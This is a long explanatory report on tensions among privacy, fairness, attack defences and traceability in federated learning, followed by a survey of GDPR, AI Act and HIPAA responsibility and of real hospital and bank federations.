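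That overhead may be higher in a real federation. Masks like those in Bonawitz and colleagues' protocol cancel only within the group that agreed on them, so each sum would need new masks, and each participant would have to upload about 55 masked updates per round instead of one. Homomorphic encryption would avoid the extra uploads, but the key holders would have to decrypt 100 overlapping totals.

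The participants in the main test also had similar data. When their data differed sharply, the method found only 67% of the culprits in five rounds, though ten rounds brought this back to 100%. With the most uneven data, it also flagged 11% of the innocent participants. Even when it works perfectly, it shows who trained on marked documents, not whose data led the model to miss a tumour.

### Does this weaken secure aggregation?

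*FedAttr* proves a limit on how much one estimate can reveal about one participant's update in one round. The limit gets tighter as the groups get larger, provided each group still leaves out a reasonable share of the participants. The proof assumes that all participants' data come from the same distribution.

But the server sees the sums as well as the estimate, so in the earlier example it can find Carla's exact update by subtracting one total from another. The same can happen in a larger federation. With ten participants, the server requests 100 sums per round, and it needs only ten suitably different sums to solve for all ten updates, just as ten equations are enough to find ten unknowns. An honest-but-curious server could do this while following the protocol. The proven limit is therefore a poor guide to what the server can learn, and in the tested set-up secure aggregation would hide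 almost nothing from it.

A safer design would have a program in trusted hardware do the subtraction and release only the estimate, or have the key holders refuse to decrypt too many overlapping totals. Better design can therefore reduce the conflict between secure aggregation and tracing, but any system that identifies one participant's contribution has to reveal something about it to someone.

The method also assumes that all parties follow the protocol, even those breaking their licence. An institution that knew about the test might rephrase the documents before training on them, which could remove the watermark.

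### When no participant can matter much

Differential privacy for whole participants creates a conflict with traceability that no design can remove, because it limits how much any one participant can affect the model. In an earlier example, a hospital's data raised the chance that the model would miss a tumour from 25% to 90%. With a privacy budget of ε = 1 for each hospital, and ignoring δ, one hospital could raise that chance to at most 25% × 2.72, or 68%. With ε = 0.1, the limit is about 28%. These limits apply to the effect itself, so a better tracing method couldn't find a larger one.

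This also makes tracing less necessary, since no single hospital can have influenced the error much. Several hospitals together can still have a large influence. If four make the same labelling mistake, their combined guarantee weakens to ε = 4, which allows the chance of a miss to rise from 25% to almost 99%.

Hospital federations can mostly avoid this conflict by protecting the privacy of individual patients instead of whole hospitals. If each patient's guarantee is ε = 0.5, the guarantee for a hospital with 10,000 patients could be as weak as ε = 5,000, which in practice is no limit. The federation can therefore trace an error to a hospital while still hiding whether a particular patient was in the data. The trace would reveal that the hospital took part, but members of a named consortium usually have no reason to hide that.

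TraceFL's developers tested it with differential privacy and found that it still named a responsible participant every time, but the noise was far too weak for the test to show that tracing works under a meaningful privacy guarantee. They report "noise" settings of 0.003 to 0.012 and "sensitivity" settings of 10 or 15. They used the Flower framework, and its *Use Differential Privacy* lists a noise multiplier and a clipping norm among the settings. If 0.012 is the noise multiplier, a single round has ε ≈ 3,900 at δ = 10⁻⁵. If it is the standard deviation of the noise, the guarantee is even weaker. Getting ε close to 1 for one round takes a multiplier of about 5, more than 400 times 0.012.

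Noise that strong would make TraceFL's rankings misleading. The neuron in the tracing example had inputs of 1 and 2 and a total of 1.2. With a noise multiplier of 5, a clipping norm of 1 and ten participants, the noise on each weight has a standard deviation of 0.5. This typically shifts the neuron's total by 0.5 × √(1² + 2²), or about 1.1. The noise would affect the total about as much as all the hospitals combined, but TraceFL would still divide 100% of the credit among the hospitals.

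### Why noise hurts small groups most

Suppose a federation counts the approvals in each group to check fairness, and adds noise with a standard deviation of 5 to each count. In a group of 20, the noise typically shifts the approval rate by 25 percentage points. In a group of 2,000, it typically shifts the rate by only 0.25 percentage points. If the true rate is 60% in both groups, the small group's published rate could easily be 35% or 85%.

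Small groups also give less reliable results without any noise, simply by chance. Watson (2026), in *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI*, compares the two kinds of error for a group of $n$ people with a true rate of $q$:

$$\text{chance: } \sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}}, \qquad \text{privacy noise: } \frac{\sqrt{2}}{\varepsilon n}.$$

If one group is a hundredth the size of another, its error from chance is ten times as large, but its error from privacy noise is a hundred times as large. With a true rate of 60%, the error from chance is about 0.11 for 20 people and 0.011 for 2,000. Privacy noise is therefore the main problem in the small group and a minor one in the large group.

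A federation can reduce the error that privacy noise adds to fairness measurements by choosing where to add the noise and by measuring less often. Suppose ten hospitals each have 20 patients from a minority group. If each hospital adds noise to its count before sharing it, the error in the combined rate is about 0.08. If they use secure aggregation and add noise only once, to the total, the error is 0.025. Checking fairness in 100 rounds instead of once, under the same total privacy budget, takes ten times as much noise each time, which would raise the error from 0.025 to 0.25.

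Training with differential privacy can also make the model itself worse for small groups. People the model predicts poorly for tend to produce larger gradients, so clipping removes more of what the model could have learned from them. If a typical patient's gradient has length 0.5 and a minority patient's has length 2, a clipping norm of 1 halves the minority patient's gradient and leaves the typical patient's unchanged. The noise added after clipping then hides a larger share of the minority group's combined contribution because the group has fewer people.

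Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov reported early evidence of this in a 2019 paper called *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*. But the loss isn't always large. Watson reproduces results from Pannekoek and Spigler, who trained neural networks on the Adult census records with ε = 0.1:

| Network | Accuracy | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.1% | 0.131 |
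| Private | 84.0% | 0.136 |
| Fair | 79.3% | 0.057 |
| Private and fair | 83.0% | 0.048 |

Privacy alone barely changed the gap, and adding both safeguards lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. Watson concludes that combining them reduced usefulness the most, but among these networks, the one with only the fairness penalty did worse than the one with both, although its results varied a lot. The Adult data have almost 49,000 records, so the groups were probably large enough that the noise had little effect. The results are therefore weak evidence of what would happen to a minority group of 20 patients.

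### What privacy and fairness each cost

Xue and Yu (2026), in *Federated fairness-aware classification under differential privacy*, worked out how much error each requirement adds. In their method, FDP-Fair, each participant adds noise to its statistics before sharing them. The server uses the statistics to estimate each person's chance of a good outcome, such as repaying a loan, then sets a different approval threshold for each group:

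$$\text{approve if}\quad \eta_a(x) \ge \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\tau(2a-1)}{2\pi_a}$$

Here $\eta_a(x)$ is the estimated chance for a person in group $a$ (0 or 1) with features $x$, $\pi_a$ is the group's share of the population, and $\tau$ sets the size of the correction. Suppose a model favours men, who are group 1 and make up 30% of applicants. With $\tau = 0.06$, men need a 60% chance of repaying and women about 46%. The men's threshold moves further from 50% because men are the smaller group.

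To find $\tau$, the server must estimate the gap at many possible values. Adding noise separately for each value would quickly use up the privacy budget, so each participant arranges its counts in a tree, where every level splits the range of values into finer parts. A tree with 14 levels divides the range into 16,384 parts, but each person affects only 14 counts. The server combines these noisy counts to estimate the gap at any value.

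With $S$ participants holding $N$ records each, the extra error is at most about

$$\underbrace{(SN)^{-\frac{\beta(1+\gamma)}{2\beta+d}}}_{\text{classification}} + \underbrace{(SN^2\varepsilon^2)^{-\frac{\beta(1+\gamma)}{2\beta+2d}}}_{\text{its privacy}} + \underbrace{(SN)^{-\frac{1+\gamma}{2\gamma}}}_{\text{fairness}} + \underbrace{(SN^2\varepsilon^2)^{-\frac{1+\gamma}{2\gamma}}}_{\text{its privacy}}$$

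leaving out constants and logarithms. The number of features is $d$, $\beta$ describes how smoothly people's chances vary with those features, and $\gamma$ is larger when fewer people are close to the threshold. The two fairness terms disappear if the most accurate classifier already meets the fairness limit.

With two features and $\beta = \gamma = 1$, the four exponents are −1/2, −1/3, −1 and −1. The last two belong to the fairness terms, which therefore shrink much faster than the others as the data grow. In a large federation, finding a fair threshold should add little error, even with privacy protection.

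However, this formula measures error relative to the best possible fair classifier, so it leaves out the accuracy lost by approving both groups at similar rates. Neither more data nor weaker privacy would restore that accuracy.

Under this formula, dividing the same records among more participants makes only the privacy terms worse. If five hospitals hold the records that one hospital used to hold, $SN$ stays the same but $SN^2$ falls to a fifth. In simulations with 7,200 records in total, Xue and Yu found that accuracy fell as they divided the records among more servers, up to five. Part of this loss comes from having each server add its own noise. Adding noise jointly under secure aggregation might avoid some of it.

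The theory assumes that all participants' data come from the same distribution and that neither group is a vanishingly small share of the population. These assumptions exclude two of the hardest cases for fairness, hospitals with different kinds of patients and very small minorities. The tests on real data used only one server, so they don't show how the method would work in a real federation. Like the version of FedFACT that adjusts a trained model, FDP-Fair needs each applicant's group for every decision.

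### Can a federation prove that it is fair?

*Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning with Verifiable Fairness Guarantees* (Ali, Abdullah and colleagues, January 2026) proposes a way for a federation to check its fairness without revealing any participant's figures. Each hospital counts the favourable and unfavourable predictions for each of two groups, adds noise to the four counts, encrypts them and sends them to the server. The server adds up the encrypted counts, and the hospitals jointly decrypt only the totals. Each hospital also commits to its counts and proves that each count is between zero and the hospital's number of records.

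That proof shows only that a count is possible, not that it is true. Suppose a hospital has 100 female patients and the model gives 40 of them a favourable prediction. The hospital could report 60, and the proof would still pass. To catch this, somebody would have to compare the count with the hospital's records. Ali and colleagues report no test with hospitals that lie about their counts.

In a test with 30 simulated hospitals, the method reduced the gap between White and non-White patients in mortality predictions from 0.231 to 0.031. The AUC, a measure of how well the model ranks patients by risk, fell from 0.872 to 0.857. This is a good result for fairness, but it isn't evidence that the verification works, because the training goal included a penalty for unfairness that could have reduced the gap without any cryptography.

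The privacy guarantee also seems weaker than claimed. The paper's formula divides ε by the number of hospitals, $n$, but the standard deviation of the hospitals' combined noise grows only with $\sqrt{n}$. If the researchers used this formula to set the noise, the actual ε with 30 hospitals would be at least 2.7 instead of the stated 0.5.

The proposal is still useful for adding up fairness counts that hospitals report honestly, although FairFed's secure sums already do much of this. The term "verifiable fairness" overstates what the proposal achieves.

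### Filters that mistake minorities for attackers

Many defences against corrupted updates rely on most participants being honest and sending similar updates. This can exclude an honest hospital whose patients are different. Suppose four hospitals send the update (1, 0), and a fifth, which treats many patients with a rare blood disorder, sends (0, 1):

| Rule | Combined update |
|---|---|
| Ordinary average | (0.8, 0.2) |
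| Median of each entry | (1, 0) |
| Average after dropping updates unlike the rest | (1, 0) |

The average keeps some of what the model could learn from the fifth hospital's patients, but both defences remove all of it. The last row uses the kind of filter that Lesaignoux and colleagues proposed. The first four hospitals' updates have a similarity to the average of 0.97, and the fifth's has 0.24, so a threshold of 0.5 would exclude the fifth hospital in this round. It could be excluded in every round if its updates keep pointing the same way.

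An attacker could also send (0, 1). A rule based only on the updates has to treat the attacker and the unusual hospital alike, so this part of the conflict is mathematical. The server needs other evidence to tell them apart, such as how well the model works for the fifth hospital's patients with and without that hospital's update. But the hospital would have to supply that evidence, and a dishonest one could make it up.

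Filters can also flag participants who aren't unusual. In the *FedAttr* experiments, FLDetector, a tool that looks for manipulated updates, flagged 14% to 24% of the innocent participants, even though everyone's data came from the same source. FLDetector normally uses ten rounds of history and had only five here, so it may do better in longer training. The test shows that a flag alone is weak evidence of misconduct, but it doesn't show that FLDetector discriminates against minorities.

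A federation can limit the length of every update instead of excluding the unusual ones. In the example, the fifth hospital would keep its full influence, because its update is no longer than the others. An attacker sending the same update would have just as much influence, so this makes the model less secure. The federation could also tell hospitals when it excludes them and let them appeal, instead of hiding exclusions from attackers as Lesaignoux and colleagues do. For a handful of named hospitals, an appeal seems worth the risk, because a person can look into each case, which would be impractical for millions of phones.

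### The conflicts and partial ways out

| Conflict | Source | Partial way out | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure aggregation hides the updates that tracing needs | Mostly design | Estimates from sums over different groups (*FedAttr*), calculated inside trusted hardware | Each estimate reveals something about a participant; the hardware can fail |
| Differential privacy for whole participants limits the influence that tracing looks for | Mathematical | Protect individual patients instead of hospitals | Others may learn about the hospital as a whole |
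| Noise hides how the model treats small groups | Mathematical, but design affects how much | Combine counts before adding noise; measure less often | Groups that are small across the whole federation |
| Clipping and noise reduce accuracy for small groups | Both | More data from those groups; noise added jointly | Rare conditions for which no more data exist |
| Equal approval rates can reduce accuracy | Mathematical when groups' true outcomes differ | Choose a fairness measure that suits the decision | Disagreement about which measure is right |
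| Hidden counts make fairness claims hard to check | Design | Encrypted totals with proofs (Ali and colleagues), plus inspections of records | False counts that nobody inspects |
| Filters can't tell unusual participants from attackers | Mathematical if they see only updates | Limit the length of updates; allow appeals | Attackers get the same benefit of the doubt |

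## Who is responsible in law, and what do real federations do?

Two Swedish healthcare organisations, Region Halland and Sahlgrenska University Hospital, wanted to train a shared model to predict which heart failure patients would be readmitted within 30 days. They chose federated learning so that neither would see the other's patient data. In autumn 2022, Sweden's privacy authority, IMY, advised them in a regulatory sandbox, a series of workshops in which a regulator and a project team work out how existing rules apply.

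### The Swedish pilot

The final report, IMY's *Federerad maskininlärning mellan två vårdgivare* (2023), considers three questions.

IMY thought that each organisation could probably train a model on its own patients' data. Swedish law lets healthcare organisations use patient data to improve the quality of their care. The law's background documents, from the 1990s, give tracking infections and complications as examples of this work. But after consulting the National Board of Health and Welfare, IMY concluded that what counts as quality work can change with technology.

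Exchanging weights was more of a problem. IMY concluded that the weights might retain information about patients, so sending them could count as disclosing personal data to the other organisation. Each organisation could use the finished model and its own records to test whether a particular person was among the other's heart failure patients, or to try to reconstruct patients' details. The two organisations estimated that this would take specialist knowledge, intent and a couple of weeks' work.

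Patient data are generally secret, even between public bodies, and IMY didn't examine whether any exception allowed such a disclosure.

IMY didn't ban the project, but it left the central step without a clear legal basis. Valadi, Åkesson and colleagues (2025) say in *From Research to Reality* that this is why the project was not extended. They have an interest in the matter, since some of them work for Scaleout, which develops federated learning software, and one works for AI Sweden, which supported the pilot.

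The technical evidence behind IMY's finding was thin. The pilot used no real patient data, and the report describes no attempt to carry out the attacks. One of the attacks also seems weak. The attacker adjusts an invented patient's details until the model predicts a readmission risk close to 100%, then concludes that this patient was probably in the training data. But a good model should predict a high risk for anyone that ill, whether or not it was trained on their records.

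IMY's conclusion still seems right for this pilot. With only two participants, each could work out the other's exact weights from the average, which is more than IMY assumed an attacker would have. Later evidence that image reconstruction often fails doesn't change the conclusion, because the pilot used tables and IMY was worried about different attacks. IMY's *English Summary* says the conclusion may not apply to other forms of federated learning. The full report mentions simpler models, less training and differential privacy as possible improvements, which the pilot didn't study.

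IMY has since been more positive about the technology. Its report *Integritet och ny teknik 2020–2024* (2025) lists two privacy advantages of federated analysis: nobody has to share the data or collect them in one place. The report also recommends that the government spend more on research into privacy-enhancing technology. It mentions the pilot but doesn't revise the earlier conclusion.

A Swedish government inquiry was also fairly favourable in June 2026. Its report, *En stärkt förmåga till modern datadelning* (Utredningen om integritetsfrämjande teknik i förvaltningen, 2026), concludes that federated learning protects privacy better than ordinary training, but that federations need to combine it with other techniques because models can retain personal data. The report notes that AI models in general have this problem.

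The inquiry also says that secret data don't count as disclosed while encryption prevents anyone from reading them. This might help with the question that IMY left open, because the inquiry is discussing secure multi-party computation, which includes secure aggregation. But it wouldn't have helped a federation of two, where each member could work out the other's update from the total.

### When do updates count as personal data?

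The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, covers information about identifiable people but not anonymous information. The privacy supervisor for the EU's institutions and the Spanish privacy agency warn federations not to assume that updates or finished models are anonymous (EDPS and AEPD, 2025). They consider local training, the exchange of updates and the finished model separately, because each may involve personal data.

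Under Opinion 28/2024 of the EDPB (2024), a board of European privacy authorities, a model is anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data about people in the training data directly from the model is "insignificant". The chance of obtaining such data by querying the model, even by accident, must also be insignificant. The authorities have to judge this case by case, considering every means that somebody is reasonably likely to use.

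The test sets no numerical limit, so a federation can't be sure of passing by choosing a privacy budget of ε = 1. According to the inquiry, there are no general guidelines for testing whether people can be re-identified. Organisations may therefore add more protection than they need, or decide not to share data at all.

In one test it describes, a "motivated intruder", someone competent but without specialist knowledge, tries to identify people using publicly available information. The Swedish pilot might well have passed, because the attacks that worried IMY required a specialist. A hospital that relied only on this test could miss the risk from another member of the federation.

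Whether data are personal can also depend on who holds them. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* in September 2025 that data with names replaced by codes aren't necessarily personal data for a recipient who can't reasonably identify anyone. By the same reasoning, a masked update might be personal data for the hospital that sends it but not for the server that receives it. The case wasn't about federated learning, so this application of the ruling is plausible but not settled.

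The EDPB's Opinion also covers unlawfully trained models. If such a model is anonymous, the unlawful training shouldn't affect its later use under the GDPR. If it isn't, an organisation that deploys somebody else's model should check how the developer obtained the training data. One hospital that trains without a legal basis could therefore create a problem for every other member of the federation.

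### Who answers to patients?

Under the GDPR, the controller has the main responsibility because it decides why and how to process personal data. Organisations that decide this together are joint controllers. A processor handles data on a controller's behalf.

IMY assumed that each of the two Swedish organisations was the controller for its own local training. It didn't analyse who was responsible for the central server, or whether the organisations were joint controllers. They might have been, because they agreed on the purpose, the model's design, the types of patient data and the number of training rounds.

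Joint controllers have to agree on who does what, but patients can exercise their rights against any of them. If several controllers are responsible for harm from the same unlawful processing, a patient can claim the full amount from one, which can then recover the others' shares. Hospitals therefore have a good reason to write a contract before training starts.

A company that runs the server on the hospitals' instructions would usually be a processor. However, IMY (2026) says in a presentation of its sandbox work that a company providing a hardware-based trusted execution environment need not be one. In the project it discusses, the controller kept all control.

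When a model misses a tumour, medical negligence or product liability law usually determines who pays. A new EU directive on product liability treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. If several manufacturers are liable for the same injury, the patient can claim the full amount from any of them. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. But the directive concerns commercial products, so it may not cover a model that public hospitals build for their own use.

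### Erasure and explanations

The GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased, with exceptions that include processing necessary for a task in the public interest. IMY identified this as the legal basis for the Swedish pilot, so a heart failure patient there might have had no right to demand erasure. The position is different if a federation relies on consent, because people can withdraw it.

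Where the right does apply, deleting a patient's record may not be enough if the model still contains personal data about them. The hospital might then have to retrain the model or use one of the unlearning methods, which don't always remove what the model memorised. A controller must also report the erasure to anyone it disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. If sending weights counts as disclosure, as IMY concluded, those recipients would include the other hospitals.

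People also have a right to meaningful information about the logic behind fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. A woman in Austria was refused a phone contract after an automated credit check. In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of how her data led to the result, and that a complicated formula wouldn't be enough.

This right requires a bank to give an explanation that the applicant can understand, but not to say whose training data shaped the model. Giving such an explanation may be hard in a vertical federation where the bank can't see the retailer's inputs. Two banks could also explain the same refusal in opposite ways if they compare the applicant with different average customers. The ruling doesn't specify which comparison they should use.

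### What does the AI Act require?

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest requirements, apart from outright bans, for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness and many AI-based medical devices. The Act excludes fraud detection from the credit category, so a federation of banks that only looks for fraud may avoid these requirements. Systems used only for scientific research are exempt.

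The table gives the main duties in the text adopted in 2024.

| Duty | What the Act asks for | Difficulty for a federation |
|---|---|---|
| Data governance | Relevant, sufficiently representative data, as free of errors as possible; checks for harmful or discriminatory bias | Nobody can examine all the data |
| Technical documentation | Where the data came from, how people selected and labelled them, and how training worked | Hospitals may describe their data differently |
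| Logging | Automatic records of events while the system is in use | The logs are spread across the hospitals that use it |
| Human oversight | People who understand the system's limits and can override or stop it | In a vertical federation, no member sees the whole calculation |
| Accuracy and security | Suitable accuracy, and protection against corrupted training data | Filters may exclude hospitals with unusual patients |

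A federation can use secure aggregation to add up each hospital's error counts and check for bias without pooling records. The 2024 text also lets providers use sensitive data such as race to detect and correct bias when they have no adequate alternative. Nobody else may access these data. This rule suits a federation well if each hospital does its own counting, but less well if the legal provider is a separate company that never holds the records.

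Human oversight is easier to arrange when a model is in use than during training. A radiologist can overrule a prediction no matter where the model was trained. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues report that in most research on human involvement in training, people correct each participant's local model. One proposal for the shared model is to have people label artificially generated examples, then train the model further on them.

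The original 2024 timetable applied these duties to credit scoring from August 2026 and to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for credit scoring and August 2028 at the latest for medical devices. A federation that planned around the original dates should check whether they still apply.

### Who is the provider of a federated model?

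Most of these duties fall on the provider, the person or organization that develops a system, or has it developed, and then sells it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer, who uses the system professionally, has fewer duties.

If six hospitals set up a company that trains the model and supplies it under the company's name, the company is probably the provider and the hospitals are deployers. Without such a company, if each hospital uses the model under its own name, each might be a provider. The Act has no category of joint provider to match the GDPR's joint controllers, so the hospitals would have to divide the work by contract.

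Personalisation makes legal responsibility harder to assign. A hospital that trains the shared model further on its own patients' data could become the provider of a new system if the change is substantial. It can avoid this if the original provider planned for the change and included it in the assessment before release. The original provider would then need to test both the shared model and how far each hospital's version might drift from it.

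A company that only runs the server or supplies the training software isn't necessarily the provider. But for a high-risk system, the Act requires a written agreement between the provider and the suppliers of components or services. In a federation, that agreement could give the provider access to logs it might otherwise lack when something goes wrong.

### The United States

US law depends more on the sector. HIPAA, the main federal law on health privacy, applies to most healthcare providers, to insurers and to companies that handle patient data for them. It no longer protects data once an expert finds that the risk of identifying someone is "very small", a test similar to the EDPB's. An organisation can also take a simpler route and remove 18 kinds of identifier, such as names and record numbers, provided it doesn't know of any way to identify people from what remains.

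A file of weights contains no names, so a US hospital might find it easier to argue that its updates fall outside the law. That argument would understate the privacy risk, because none of the attacks on updates needs names in the file. HIPAA lets patients see and correct their records but gives no general right to have them erased.

For loans, the two systems are closer. US lenders have to give applicants the specific reasons for a refusal, or tell them they can ask for the reasons. Using a federated model wouldn't remove this duty.

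### What holds federations back?

Legal uncertainty seems to be a common obstacle. For *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025) interviewed 21 people between May and September 2025, all with experience of federations of organisations. Four worked for organisations that hold data, ten for technology providers and seven in research. Nine worked on healthcare and three on finance. In interviews of 30 to 60 minutes, the researchers asked open questions about each person's role and the barriers they had met.

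The researchers then compared how often 12 challenges came up in the interviews and in the 200 most-cited papers on cross-silo federated learning. The papers concentrated on technical problems such as communication and differences between participants' data. The interviewees talked more about organisational problems, such as potential members not knowing what federated learning is. Few interviewees saw communication as a major challenge, but as a group they consistently named legal privacy requirements as a major obstacle. The researchers found little work on how to assess those requirements.

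Many projects fail while organisations are still negotiating over costs, privacy and what each will gain. One person from a technology provider said the main bottlenecks are "often organizational or contractual rather than technical". Because each federation settles these questions differently, new federations can't easily copy an earlier agreement. Organisations such as hospitals also tend to have much less money for this than the technology companies that train models on phones.

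The study is good evidence that important problems get too little research, but weaker evidence that researchers are working on the wrong ones. People may rarely mention communication because hospitals have reliable connections, or because earlier research largely solved the problem. Lists of the most-cited papers also favour older work. Only four interviewees came from organisations that hold data, so the interviews may reflect technology providers' difficulties more than hospitals' reasons for declining to join.

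Kuo and colleagues' table of 16 challenges includes equal contributions from members, unclear evaluation standards, and trust between the parties. It doesn't include bias between groups of patients or customers, or tracing a prediction to its sources. Because the interviewers asked about barriers to adoption, these omissions suggest that the two issues rarely decide whether a federation goes ahead, though people may still care about them.

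### Hospitals and banks

Hospitals have trained useful models together. *Federated learning for predicting clinical outcomes in patients with COVID-19* (Dayan et al., 2021) used data from 20 institutions to predict how much oxygen patients would need. The shared model's average AUC across the sites was 16% higher than that of models trained at a single site. *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection* (Pati et al., 2022) trained a model on brain scans from 6,314 patients at 71 sites. The model was 33% better at outlining the part of the tumour that surgeons target than a model trained on public data.

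These results are strong on accuracy, but the evidence on responsibility is much weaker. Dayan and colleagues describe federated learning as "maintaining data anonymity", an assumption that European privacy authorities now warn against. They found that the model worked about as well when hospitals shared only a quarter of their weight updates. Sharing less may make an attack harder, but it doesn't provide a guarantee as differential privacy does. The main results of both studies compare models or hospitals, not groups of patients, and don't trace predictions to the hospitals behind them.

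Other projects have turned out smaller than planned. Halmstad University's *Federated learning and synthetic data generation* describes a project involving three Swedish regions. The aim was to train a model on heart failure data from several of them. The results published by Vinnova, Sweden's innovation agency, mention federated learning only "within a region" and give no reason for the change. But training within one region avoids the question, which IMY left unsettled, of whether one healthcare organisation may legally disclose patient data to another through federated learning.

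Newer proposals include stronger protection from the start. *A sandbox study proposal for private and distributed health data analysis* (2025) describes Health Data Bank, a platform designed to comply with the EU's new rules on sharing health data. In its experiments, combining differential privacy with secure aggregation gave a significantly better balance between privacy and useful results. The paper is still a study proposal and offers no evidence from patient care.

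Banks have a reason to cooperate on payment fraud, because criminals move money between them and each bank sees only part of the trail. In 2025, the payment network Swift reported a trial with 13 banks that combined federated learning with other privacy technology. The shared model was twice as good at finding known fraud as a model trained on one bank's data. But the trial used ten million artificial transactions, so it doesn't show how many real customers the model would wrongly flag, or whether it would flag some groups more often.

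Kuo and colleagues interviewed three people from finance, only one of whom worked on a system already in production. Fraud detection would be a good place to test for bias, since a false alarm can block somebody's wages or rent. But the AI Act makes an exception for fraud detection, so it may be up to banks whether to run such tests.
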